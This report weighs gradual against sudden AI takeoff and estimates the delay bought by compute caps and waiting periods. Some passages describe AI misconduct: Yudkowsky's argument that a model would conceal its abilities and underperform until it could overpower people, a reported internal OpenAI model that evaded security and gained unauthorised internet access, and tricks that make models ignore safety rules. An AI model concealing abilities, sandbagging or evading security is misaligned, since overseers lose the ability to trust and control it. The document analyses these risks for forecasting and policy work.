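| Irregular, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Complete attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

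Neither model solved any of Irregular's elite tasks. GPT-6 Astra did much better on all the other tests, but AISI's was the only one where the result changed from never succeeding to always succeeding. Greater reliability at each stage could explain that change. If a network had 20 equally hard stages, raising success at each from 80% to 99% would raise overall success from 1% to 82%. It is also plausible that the other model lacked a necessary ability, because Constantin reports that the newer models formed hypotheses and ran experiments in a way AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Results for each stage would help distinguish between these explanations.

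The test also doesn't show progress beyond the threshold. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have perfect scores, but a typical run cost $168 with the newer model, down from $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 security tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI could not tell whether the model was also much better at finding flaws. Companies that used it reported far more flaws, but they had also started to spend far more on looking for them.

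Seven months is far less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity. Yet Epoch AI thinks that if abilities like these became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, was undecided about whether people had overstated the model's abilities. But he pointed out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that straight lines on graphs do not rule out huge jumps in practical impact.

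A company that avoids training its models to attack networks may still cross such a threshold. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks these abilities increasingly come from general improvements in programming and in working independently, which are the improvements AI companies most want to sell.

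## Models of gradual progress and how their predictions differ

Many people who expect gradual progress also think AI will transform the world, some of them within a few years. But they doubt the change will come without warning. They expect the last systems before a transformative one to be almost as useful, so large effects would build up while people can still respond. Yudkowsky and others who expect a threshold think those earlier systems may have little visible effect. The two sides have argued about this since 2008.

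### Many small innovations or a few large ones

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on a blog that year. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which summarises this debate and a later one, Hanson expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. In the industrial revolution, gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Many people's inventions changed the world over decades, with no single moment when industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky expected the change to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting.

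How far one laboratory can get ahead depends largely on the size of a typical innovation. Suppose AI software becomes about 21,000 times as efficient over some period. That could come from a thousand innovations that each add 1%, or from three that each multiply efficiency by nearly 28. If a laboratory misses one innovation, its rivals' software will be 1% more efficient than its own in the first case and nearly 28 times as efficient in the second. Hanson's picture of progress is close to the first case, in which everyone builds on everyone else's work and nobody gets far ahead.

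The evidence since then is mixed. Hanson expected the first AIs to be computer copies of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Epoch AI suggests that a handful of ideas account for much of the gain in training efficiency, which would also make progress lumpier than Hanson expected. But ideas spread between AI laboratories, so even a large innovation may not keep one laboratory ahead for long.

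### A slightly worse system comes first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano presented the best-known version of the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. If an AI system can transform the world, a slightly worse one should have enormous effects too. Economic growth would therefore become very high before it became extreme.

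Christiano turned this into a prediction that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any past growth of the world economy. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

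History mostly follows the pattern he predicts, even during the Industrial Revolution. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The only cases seem to be from before 3000 BC, and estimates of world output for that period are little more than guesses.

Christiano also argued that a slow takeoff brings large effects sooner. If superintelligence arrives on a given date, the world will already have been changing for years by then in a slow takeoff, but will have hardly changed in a fast one. Yudkowsky objected to holding the date fixed, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually think superintelligence is harder to reach, and so tend to expect the large effects later than he does.

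Yudkowsky raised this and many other objections when he and Christiano discussed the post in an online chat (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He accepted that a new technology nearly always has a precursor, but not that the precursor has most of the effect. The Chicago pile was almost critical an hour before it went critical. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added only a little to existing methods and still broke the trend in Go. He added that if precursors usually had a good part of the effect, a company with nearly all of Amazon's ideas should have come first and now be worth about a tenth as much. He struggled to think of a clear case like that.

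The Amazon example is weaker than it looks. Amazon took most of the market, but people could buy online from other shops, and online shopping as a whole grew for years. A narrow measure can jump while a broader one rises smoothly. Which measure matters depends on whether the danger comes from one project or from AI in general.

He had better arguments for why precursors might go unnoticed. One is that regulators can keep useful AI off the market for years, so self-driving cars, for example, may be technically ready long before they add much to the economy. Another is that a small improvement in an AI system's ability to hide what it does could completely change its behaviour. A system that can conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions has good reason to behave well, because people would probably catch it misbehaving, but a system that is sure it can conceal everything does not have that reason.

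Concealment could also distort the economic record. Suppose an AI system's abilities double every six months, and it would need four times its present abilities to overpower people. Its best plan would be to appear less capable than it is for the year it needs to reach that level. AI's contribution to economic growth would then look disappointing in the year before a catastrophe.

Steady growth can fail Christiano's test even if nothing is hidden. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows 3%. Total output rises by 16% in the first two years, by 80% in the third and more than fivefold in the fourth. The first one-year doubling starts soon after the end of the second year, with no four-year doubling before it.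 If the AI part triples every year instead, the four-year doubling does come first. AI grows smoothly in both cases, so a failed test would not show that AI itself had jumped.

Christiano's reply to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees resembles AI Impacts'. He argues that evolution was not selecting for skill at technology, whereas AI companies do aim for usefulness. This is a reason to expect smooth progress in whatever companies are trying to improve, but a much weaker reason to expect it in abilities that nobody is aiming for, such as concealment.

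### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' study of past technologies is the most systematic evidence on how common sudden progress is. For each of 38 trends, AI Impacts extrapolated past progress and compared new records with the extrapolation. If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at the old rate. Because only five years passed, this is a 95-year discontinuity.

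The researchers found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, spread over 20 of the trends. Many came in trends so short or erratic that nobody could say what ought to have happened next. But ten events clearly beat an established trend by more than a century, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes each of them:

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress skipped |
|---|---|---|
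| Pyramid of Djoser | height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, First World War | height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
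| George Washington Bridge | longest bridge span | over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

About a third of the trends had at least one jump of this size. AI Impacts chose these trends because they looked likely to contain jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably lower. The average trend had about a one in a thousand chance of a large, clear jump in any given year, but such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend.

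Several of the jumps were less useful than they sound. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. Grace found that features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for everything else. This fits Christiano's argument that progress is smoother in the things people most want to improve.

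The two Atlantic crossings, by plane and by missile, fit the threshold view better. The first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour. If it had also had the range to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ships' speed. But planes could not cross until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping, so gradual gains in their speed did not affect the record until their range, which was also improving gradually, reached that minimum. By then, they could cross at about four times the speed of the best liners. Missiles had to produce a jump for a similar reason, since an unpowered missile can only travel that far if it is already going extremely fast.

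Grace points out that someone tracking rocket speeds could have predicted the missile jump. Forecasters could try the same with AI by tracking each ability that a dangerous task needs, including those not yet useful on their own.

Grace also noticed that discontinuities tend to come with lasting changes in the speed of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. For superconductors, progress went from about 0.4 degrees a year to 5.7. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a discontinuity in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

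Whether something counts as a jump also depends on what trend the researchers assume. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fits the record of warship sizes better. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* similarly notes that world output over the past 10,000 years roughly fits a single hyperbolic curve, even though the Industrial Revolution was sudden on a scale of millennia.

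Only two of the trends, computer chess and image recognition, involved AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. The image recognition trend covered only two years before the AlexNet program's famous advance in 2012. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, a ten-year jump would multiply the length of tasks AI can complete by about a billion. The study is good evidence against expecting such a jump, but it provides little evidence about jumps of a year or two.

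### Reasons to expect AI to be different

AI Impacts also reviewed arguments that general-purpose AI is unusually likely to cause a jump in progress and found none compelling, though it considers the question open.

One argument for a discontinuity in AI progress is that intelligence might depend on a single simple method, which somebody could discover in one step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet discontinuities are rare. Another argument is that the first general AI might have very large effects from the start, just as the first plane was about 40 feet wide, with no tiny planes before it. AI Impacts thinks that important effects nearly always show up in some broader measure that other technologies were already improving.

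A third argument is that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained the first human-level system could immediately run huge numbers of copies. AI Impacts replies by comparing this to the release of a better audio player, which can spread to every computer overnight but replaces one that is nearly as good. This reply works well if the previous AI system was almost as useful as the new one. It fails if the previous system fell just short of a threshold, as on AISI's hardest network, where one model never succeeded and a later one succeeded every time. In that case, the new copies would replace copies of a system that could not do the job at all.

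Since AI Impacts wrote, the argument from self-improvement has gained the most support. AI Impacts said that positive feedback is common but very rarely becomes fast enough to dominate, and asked for quantitative reasons to think AI was an exception. METR's estimate that AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's own work, is one such reason, although it doesn't show that the feedback will dominate.

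### Davidson's model of automation

In 2023, before his work on the returns ratio, Tom Davidson wrote a report for Open Philanthropy that quantified the gradual view. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that using AI for a task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised them. The measure describes what AI could do if people used it, so it can rise while the economy barely changes. He estimated that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

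The model measures the distance between the two points in effective compute, the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. He thought anything from ten times to a hundred million times was plausible.

He then worked out how quickly developers would cross this gap. In a simple version, higher spending and better chips and software together multiply effective compute by ten about every two years, so crossing the gap takes eight years. A more detailed version includes more obstacles to increasing investment and takes 12 years. But AI would automate more and more software and chip research along the way, which cuts the time to five years.

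Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions. Ruling out impossible combinations, such as a very large gap when full automation is fairly easy, lowered the median time to about four years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work lowered it to about three. In a tenth of these simulations the time was less than 0.8 years, and in another tenth it was more than 12.5. His own estimates, which allowed for delays and jumps that the model leaves out, had the same median of three years but a wider range. He also expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do all cognitive tasks.

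In this model, AI's abilities improve continuously with effective compute, and AI takes over tasks one after another. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares the result to skiing down Mount Everest, which could be gradual, continuous, fast and terrifying at the same time.

Some of the model's inputs are now out of date. Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubled about once a year, whereas Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that it triples each year. The world's AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year. If the largest training runs grow at that rate too, their effective compute rises about tenfold a year. They would then cross Davidson's 10,000-fold gap in about four years, rather than the eight in his simple version, even without any further speed-up from automation. But nobody knows how large the gap really is, and the model leaves out shortages of training data.

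No model has clearly replaced Davidson's compute-centric one. A reader later commented on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson's summary of his findings, that his model is "still (unfortunately)" the best in the world. Researchers have instead worked on parts of the problem. Forethought has estimated the returns ratio for software alone, and Davidson's 2026 paper with Halperin and others adds feedback through the economy. METR now estimates how much AI speeds up research at a real company, which Davidson had to derive from assumptions.

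### Slow adoption outside the laboratory

A different kind of gradualism concerns what happens after a company has built a capable system. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI as something like a separate species. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Both took decades to change how people live and work.

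Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, with more emphasis on AI's importance. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of social change will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. The researchers want people to ask how testing could become faster and more efficient, instead of ending the discussion there.

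Yudkowsky had made nearly the same point about medicine in 2021. He argued that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little, because design is no longer what delays vaccines. But he drew a very different conclusion. If institutions are slow, AI will have little effect on the economy until it can get around them, and by then it may be too late to respond. Slow adoption is therefore compatible with a sudden catastrophe, and it would remove one of the warnings that Christiano expects.

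Slow adoption also offers little protection if the most important use of AI is inside the companies that build it. Those companies don't need a regulator's approval or a sales team to use their own models for research, and their employees can start before release. Claude took over most of Anthropic's coding in just over a year, far faster than electricity spread through factories.

Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, leading AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. This is good evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers, although a feedback loop in AI progress doesn't require AI to replace them.

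*Lossy self-improvement* takes a middle position, arguing that AI does contribute to its own development but that this will not lead to a fast takeoff. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* separates how fast models improve from how fast the rest of society changes as a result, two questions that people often merge. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is a strong case that society will change gradually. To support the claim that models will also improve gradually, it has to be combined with the diminishing returns and shortages of computing power that might slow the feedback inside a company.

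### What each view predicts

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the current case for fast, transformative change into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Christiano's version of gradualism is compatible with all three if AI has large effects along the way. Kapoor and colleagues mainly dispute the third claim.

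| | Threshold view (Yudkowsky) | Gradual takeoff (Christiano) | Normal technology (Kapoor and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Few, and easy to dismiss; AI may hide its abilities | Many, because weaker systems have large effects first | Tests of open-ended research can give early warning |
| Leaders and followers | One project may get far ahead | Several competitors stay fairly close | Highly capable models remain widely available |
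| Economic effects before takeoff | Possibly very small | Very large, including a four-year doubling | Large in the end, but slow to arrive |
| Value of early caution | Very high, because safety methods must work the first time | High, but people can also learn and correct mistakes later | Highest for reforming institutions and making society more resilient |

The events of 2025 and 2026 fit the gradual view's predictions about warning signs fairly well. Christiano predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. AI has become a useful research assistant before becoming able to do the research alone, and outsiders have measured some of the effect. The threshold view fits the progress of particular abilities better, as the results on AISI's hardest network show. None of this evidence tests Yudkowsky's prediction about concealment, because successful concealment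 would leave nothing to observe.

The leading companies have also stayed close together. Google's Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview in AISI's attack tests. This is evidence against a single project getting far ahead, at least so far. The gap might widen if progress accelerates, because the same delay would then mean a larger difference in ability. One company could therefore gain a decisive lead without any discontinuity. For example, a company six months behind trails the leader by a factor of two if abilities double every six months, but by a factor of 64 if they double every month.

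Christiano's prediction about the economy remains untested. World output is growing far more slowly than the 19% a year needed to double it in four years, but it hasn't doubled in a single year either, so the four-year doubling could still come first. If AI took over nearly all AI research while the world economy was still growing at 3%, that would be evidence against his view. Growth figures like these could not distinguish the threshold view from the normal-technology view, however, because both expect the economy to respond slowly.

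Whether progress is gradual or sudden matters for decisions about caution mainly because it changes what has to be ready beforehand. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of tricks that get language models to ignore their safety rules. When companies find such a trick now, they block it in the next version. They could keep doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one a system might become too powerful to modify safely before the fix was ready. Under the threshold view, safety researchers must therefore solve the important problems in advance, without practising on systems that are nearly as dangerous. They can learn from weaker systems under the gradual view, and preparing governments to deal with many competing developers becomes more useful.

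The two sides also agree on some policies. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out policies that fit both the fast scenario of *AI 2027* and the view that AI is a normal technology. Safety cannot depend on training alone, because nobody has solved the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. AI should not control critical systems by itself, independent auditors should check developers, and nobody should let AI improve itself unmonitored.

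They can also agree that smooth progress may be too fast for people to keep up with. Suppose a government takes three years to write a law and bring it into force. In Davidson's median case, a law drafted when AI could do a fifth of all cognitive tasks would take effect when AI could do all of them. Or suppose the law is meant for AI agents that succeed half the time at tasks that take a person 12 hours. If task length doubles every seven months, agents will be able to manage tasks that take a person about ten working weeks when the law takes effect. If it doubles every four months, they will manage tasks that take a person about three years.

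## How much time a slowdown buys

A government that needs three years to bring a law into force can try to work faster or try to slow AI down. Pacing means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given capability, without necessarily stopping work. In 2026 a few AI companies tried mild forms of pacing, and researchers estimated how much time these and stronger measures would gain. The estimates range from two days to several years, mainly because some measures slow all AI research while others delay only one step.

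### Slower research or weaker feedback

Pacing can slow AI research, or weaken the feedback by which better AI speeds research up. These are separate in Burtsev's model. Without feedback, halving the speed of research exactly doubles the time to every level of capability, so "AGI" would take 48 years instead of 24, and "ASI" 192 instead of 96. R at each level stays the same.

With feedback, the times almost double, falling slightly short because an improvement still takes half a year to feed back into research. In the scenario weakly above the threshold, AGI would take about 25 years instead of 12.9.

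Other restraints act on the feedback itself. A rule that keeps new models out of research lowers the gain, and a waiting period before their use lengthens the delay. Burtsev's equation gives these results for his "rapid transition" scenario:

| Change to the scenario | Years to "AGI" | Months from "AGI" to "ASI" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 5 |
| Half the research speed | 7.7 | 6 |
| Half the gain | 7.2 | 19 |
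| Twice the feedback delay | 5.6 | 9 |

Halving the speed and halving the gain delay AGI by about the same amount. But halving the speed adds only about a month to the time from AGI to ASI, while halving the gain more than triples it. By that stage, R is so high that the feedback delay limits the pace more than the amount of research does. A measure can therefore delay AGI by years but barely lengthen the most dangerous period, between AGI and ASI.

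Laboratories can also exercise restraint by sharing less with each other. The two laboratories in the earlier example had a joint R of 1.1. If they shared half as much, their joint R would fall to 0.9, below the threshold, without either doing less research.

In practice, a limit on computing power would probably lower R as well as slow research, because a company with fewer chips can test fewer of its AI's ideas. Burtsev notes that extra computing power can also strengthen the gain, help more of it survive development or shorten the cycle.

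### Cutting research compute tenfold

Research compute is the computing power a company uses for experiments, AI research agents and training. If a company suddenly had only a tenth as much and cut all three uses in proportion, takeoff would take about six times as long, according to an estimate made with a version of the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. The 80% interval is 3.5 to 8 times as long, and the baseline is a company whose compute stays constant rather than growing.

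The estimate treats AI development as one long training run:

dE/dt = T · A

E is the effective compute that has gone into the company's best model, T is the computing power the company devotes to training, and A is software efficiency, as before. The growth rate of E is T · A/E, so if T falls to a tenth of its level, the model at first improves a tenth as fast. The company keeps the model it has, so its best model doesn't get worse.

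Progress then regains some of its lost speed. Software keeps improving while E hardly rises, so T · A/E climbs until E grows as fast as A. From then on, the speed of progress depends on how much the cut has slowed software research. That research has lost nine tenths of its experiments and AI agents, but it probably slows by less than a factor of ten, perhaps a factor of four, because researchers would drop the least useful experiments first.

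However, a company with less hardware needs better software to reach the same capability, and software is harder to improve the better it already is. Combining the two effects gives the overall slowdown, N:

N = m^(1/(1+β)) · 10^(β/(1+β))

Here m is the immediate slowdown in software research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the growth law. With m = 4 and β = 0.8, N is 6. N would be 4 if ideas didn't get harder to find at all, and would approach 10 if they got harder extremely quickly.

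Most simulations of takeoff instead multiply all the computing power ever spent on training by the latest software efficiency, a method that handles a sudden cut badly. Dividing that total by ten exaggerates the slowdown, because the company appears to lose most of the ability it already has. If the modeller leaves the total alone, each new algorithm appears to improve old training runs without using more computing power, and the cut slows progress by only about half or less.

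The sixfold figure is uncertain mostly because nobody knows exactly how fast software is improving now. It also depends on how much research relies on experiments, which the modellers estimated by polling AI researchers. If the cut came two years before AI could fully automate coding, the slowdown would be about fivefold. The slowdown could also be larger than estimated, because the modellers left out the fact that companies sometimes have to train a new model from scratch, which would be much harder with a tenth of the chips.

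The effect may be smaller because many good ideas needed little computing power. About half of the advances in one catalogue of algorithmic innovations could have been made with eight or fewer of Nvidia's H100 chips. But if Epoch AI is right that a few ideas that work only at large scale explain much of the progress, the other half may have contributed most of it. A cut in research compute is also harder to get around than an ordinary shortage of chips for experiments, because a company can't make up for it with millions of AI researchers, who need the same chips.

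### Slower growth in computing power

A milder policy would let computing power keep growing, but more slowly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, conclude that if research compute grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Their formula is:

growth of task length = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of research compute

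γ (gamma) measures how strongly task length responds to the computing power used in training. The 1 represents the effect of bigger training runs, and λ/β, the returns ratio, represents the effect of better algorithms from more experiments. Both effects shrink in proportion when computing power grows more slowly. If it grew half as fast, a task-length doubling time of seven months would become 14 months.

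The formula requires γ to stay constant. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family differ in training compute but very little in algorithms. A constant γ explained about 91% of the variation, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its training. They don't consider this decisive, because they tested only two families and the largest models did slightly worse than the formula implies.

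They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which the growth of computing power slows around 2028. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones have longer delays because more of the progress towards them must happen after the slowdown begins.

These figures assume that experiments are the only input to better algorithms, so AI researchers make no difference and software progress cannot keep accelerating by itself. That was a reasonable simplification in 2025, but it is harder to defend now that METR has found AI speeding up research at Anthropic. If AI researchers can find better algorithms without more experiments, slower growth in computing power gains less time than the formula implies.

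The formula also shows that a one-time loss of computing power delays all later milestones by the same amount, while slower growth delays distant milestones more than near ones. If a company lost nine tenths of its research compute but then resumed growth of 3.3-fold a year, it would make up the loss in just under two years, and every later milestone would arrive about two years late. Halving the growth rate would instead double the wait for every milestone.

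### Caps, waiting periods and training delays

A compute cap limits how much computing power a developer may use to improve capabilities. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe an illustrative company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The company could use the freed chips to serve customers or run safety research.

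The estimate fits the sixfold slowdown reasonably well. Going from 64% to 15% is a little more than a fourfold cut, which corresponds to roughly a threefold slowdown under the formula for N. A six-month takeoff would then take about a year and a half. Both estimates come from the same line of modelling, so this is not independent support.

A cap on the share of computing power also weakens as a company grows. If the company's total computing power rises 3.3-fold a year, after about 15 months 15% of the new total equals 64% of the old one. To keep research at the lower level, regulators would have to keep reducing the percentage or set the cap as an absolute amount.

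Capabilities research is also hard to define. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety. This covers experiments, training, the production of training data and the AI agents that help with any of them. Under their proposal, companies would log and classify every computing job and publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean don't think the basic version could withstand determined cheating, but they argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%.

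Some loopholes would be hard to spot in the totals. A company could serve customers and then train on their conversations, or pay another firm to generate training data. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Larsen and Dean belong to, therefore proposes banning both practices. Companies could also generate and stockpile data before a cap took effect.

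The blogger felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, suggests also limiting the size of any single training run, so that a company couldn't spend its whole research allowance on one enormous model. This would also help catch false labels, since a large training run is harder to pass off as something else than many small experiments are. A limit on training runs would not be enough alone, because most research compute goes to experiments.

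A waiting period restricts the use of new models but not chips. Amodei has proposed that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve its successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but says developers need to slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely.

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter period of 14 days. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the period applies after the company trains any model that "advances the frontier". BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to commercial pressure and reports that Anthropic may lengthen it over time.

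Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wants to use the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. In September, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

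Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Model to estimate what Anthropic's measures and Amodei's longer waiting period would achieve. The table adds Larsen and Dean's estimate for a cap:

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research | the intelligence explosion | about a year |
| 60–90 day waiting period | full automation of AI research | about 2 months |
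| 60–90 day waiting period | automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay of one training run | dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

The six-week delay achieves so little because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and AI agents can keep looking for better algorithms, so the training run that starts in January will be more efficient than one that started in November. The delay also happens only once. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

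A 14-day waiting period does more because it applies again to each new model. The delays don't simply add up, though, because the company can keep using the previous model for research while the newest one waits, and loses only the extra progress the newest one would have added. Lifland estimates that a waiting period therefore delays full automation by roughly its own length, and the later milestone by up to about twice that.

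Amodei, by contrast, calls the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since Anthropic may lose a large part of its lead while the date at which dangerous AI arrives hardly changes. That makes the delay a poor way to gain time, though it may still be worthwhile if the extra security work succeeds.

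The waiting-period estimates are probably too high for the current rules. Lifland assumed that the 60-to-90-day period would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic's rule covers only models that advance the frontier, so a series of small updates or scaffold improvements might not trigger it. If such fast improvements had an R above 1 by themselves, delaying new models would do little to restrain the feedback.

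All these figures are also medians from wide ranges, and they come from a single group that wants much stronger restraint than Amodei does. The ranking of the measures is more reliable than the numbers, because it follows from how much of the research process each measure affects and for how long.

The AI Futures Project also compared stronger versions of the two approaches. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The other would bar them from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finished training. The group found that the nine-month rule slows progress less than the computing rule at lower levels of capability and more at higher ones. Similarly, in Burtsev's model, a longer delay lengthens the passage from AGI to ASI more than slower research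 does.

A waiting period has another advantage for people who disagree about takeoff, because it slows progress much more if feedback is strong. If feedback is weak, older models are nearly as useful for research as newer ones, so the rule slows progress little. A cap on computing power slows research in both cases. But companies would have to apply either measure consistently, and so far they have mostly slowed down case by case. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead.

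### When restraint leads to a later jump

Restraint can also create an overhang, a stock of unused means of progress, such as chips or better algorithms, that lets developers make a quick jump when restraint ends. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe how the cost of training a model to a given level keeps falling as hardware and algorithms improve. If a rule stops companies from training larger models but not from improving hardware or algorithms, the gap between the model they could train and the one they are allowed to train therefore keeps growing.

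AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for this to cause a jump. The restraint must end suddenly, or companies must find a way around it, and progress must be able to catch up with where it would otherwise have been. There is therefore no jump if the limit lasts and is well enforced, however many chips pile up, or if it ends suddenly but progress resumes at its old rate.

A slowdown could well end suddenly. A rule can expire, a court can strike it down, or a government can abandon it when a rival country makes a breakthrough. The AI Futures Project worries most about international agreements, because they could last for years and leave a great deal of "dry tinder", such as chips that nobody is using for capabilities research.

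It is less clear how fully progress could catch up after a pause. AI Impacts asks how good a model of GPT-4's size would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018. One estimate is that the computing power needed for a given quality halved every eight months. At that rate, the 2018 model would have been about as good as one trained four years later with a 64th of GPT-4's computing power, so chips alone would not have been enough to match GPT-4. But a pause on training runs would let some software research continue, so companies would already have some of the software improvements they needed when it ended.

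Several things would keep companies from catching up completely after a slowdown. A very large training run goes better if the company has recently done a slightly smaller one, and some algorithms can only be found or tested at large scale. Weaker models also earn less money, attract less investment and help less with research. AI Impacts thinks companies would partly catch up, and doubts that there is a good historical comparison.

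A slowdown might also shrink the supply of chips. felipecalerof argues that if restraint lasts for years, lower demand would slow improvements in hardware, because chipmakers learn by producing in volume. Epoch AI expects investors to expand computing power in steps, checking the returns on each before paying for the next. Without larger models, they might not order the chips, and a company would then have to wait for new data centres before it could catch up. A cap on capabilities research gives much less of this protection, because the chips would already be running for customers and the company could switch them back to research almost at once.

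A temporary ban on larger training runs might delay progress by less than the length of the ban, because hardware and software can keep improving in the meantime. Suppose the effective compute of the largest training run normally grows 9.9-fold a year, 3.3-fold from hardware and threefold from software. A government then bans larger runs for a year. Hardware keeps growing at its usual rate, and software research continues at half its usual pace, making software 1.7 times as efficient by the end of the year. When the ban ends, companies can immediately start a run with 5.7 times as much effective compute as the last one, compared with 9.9 times if there had been no ban.

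Without the ban, it would have been 9.9 times as much, a difference of just under three months at the normal rate of growth. The 12-month ban has therefore delayed all later progress by about three months, because companies made up the other nine in a single step.

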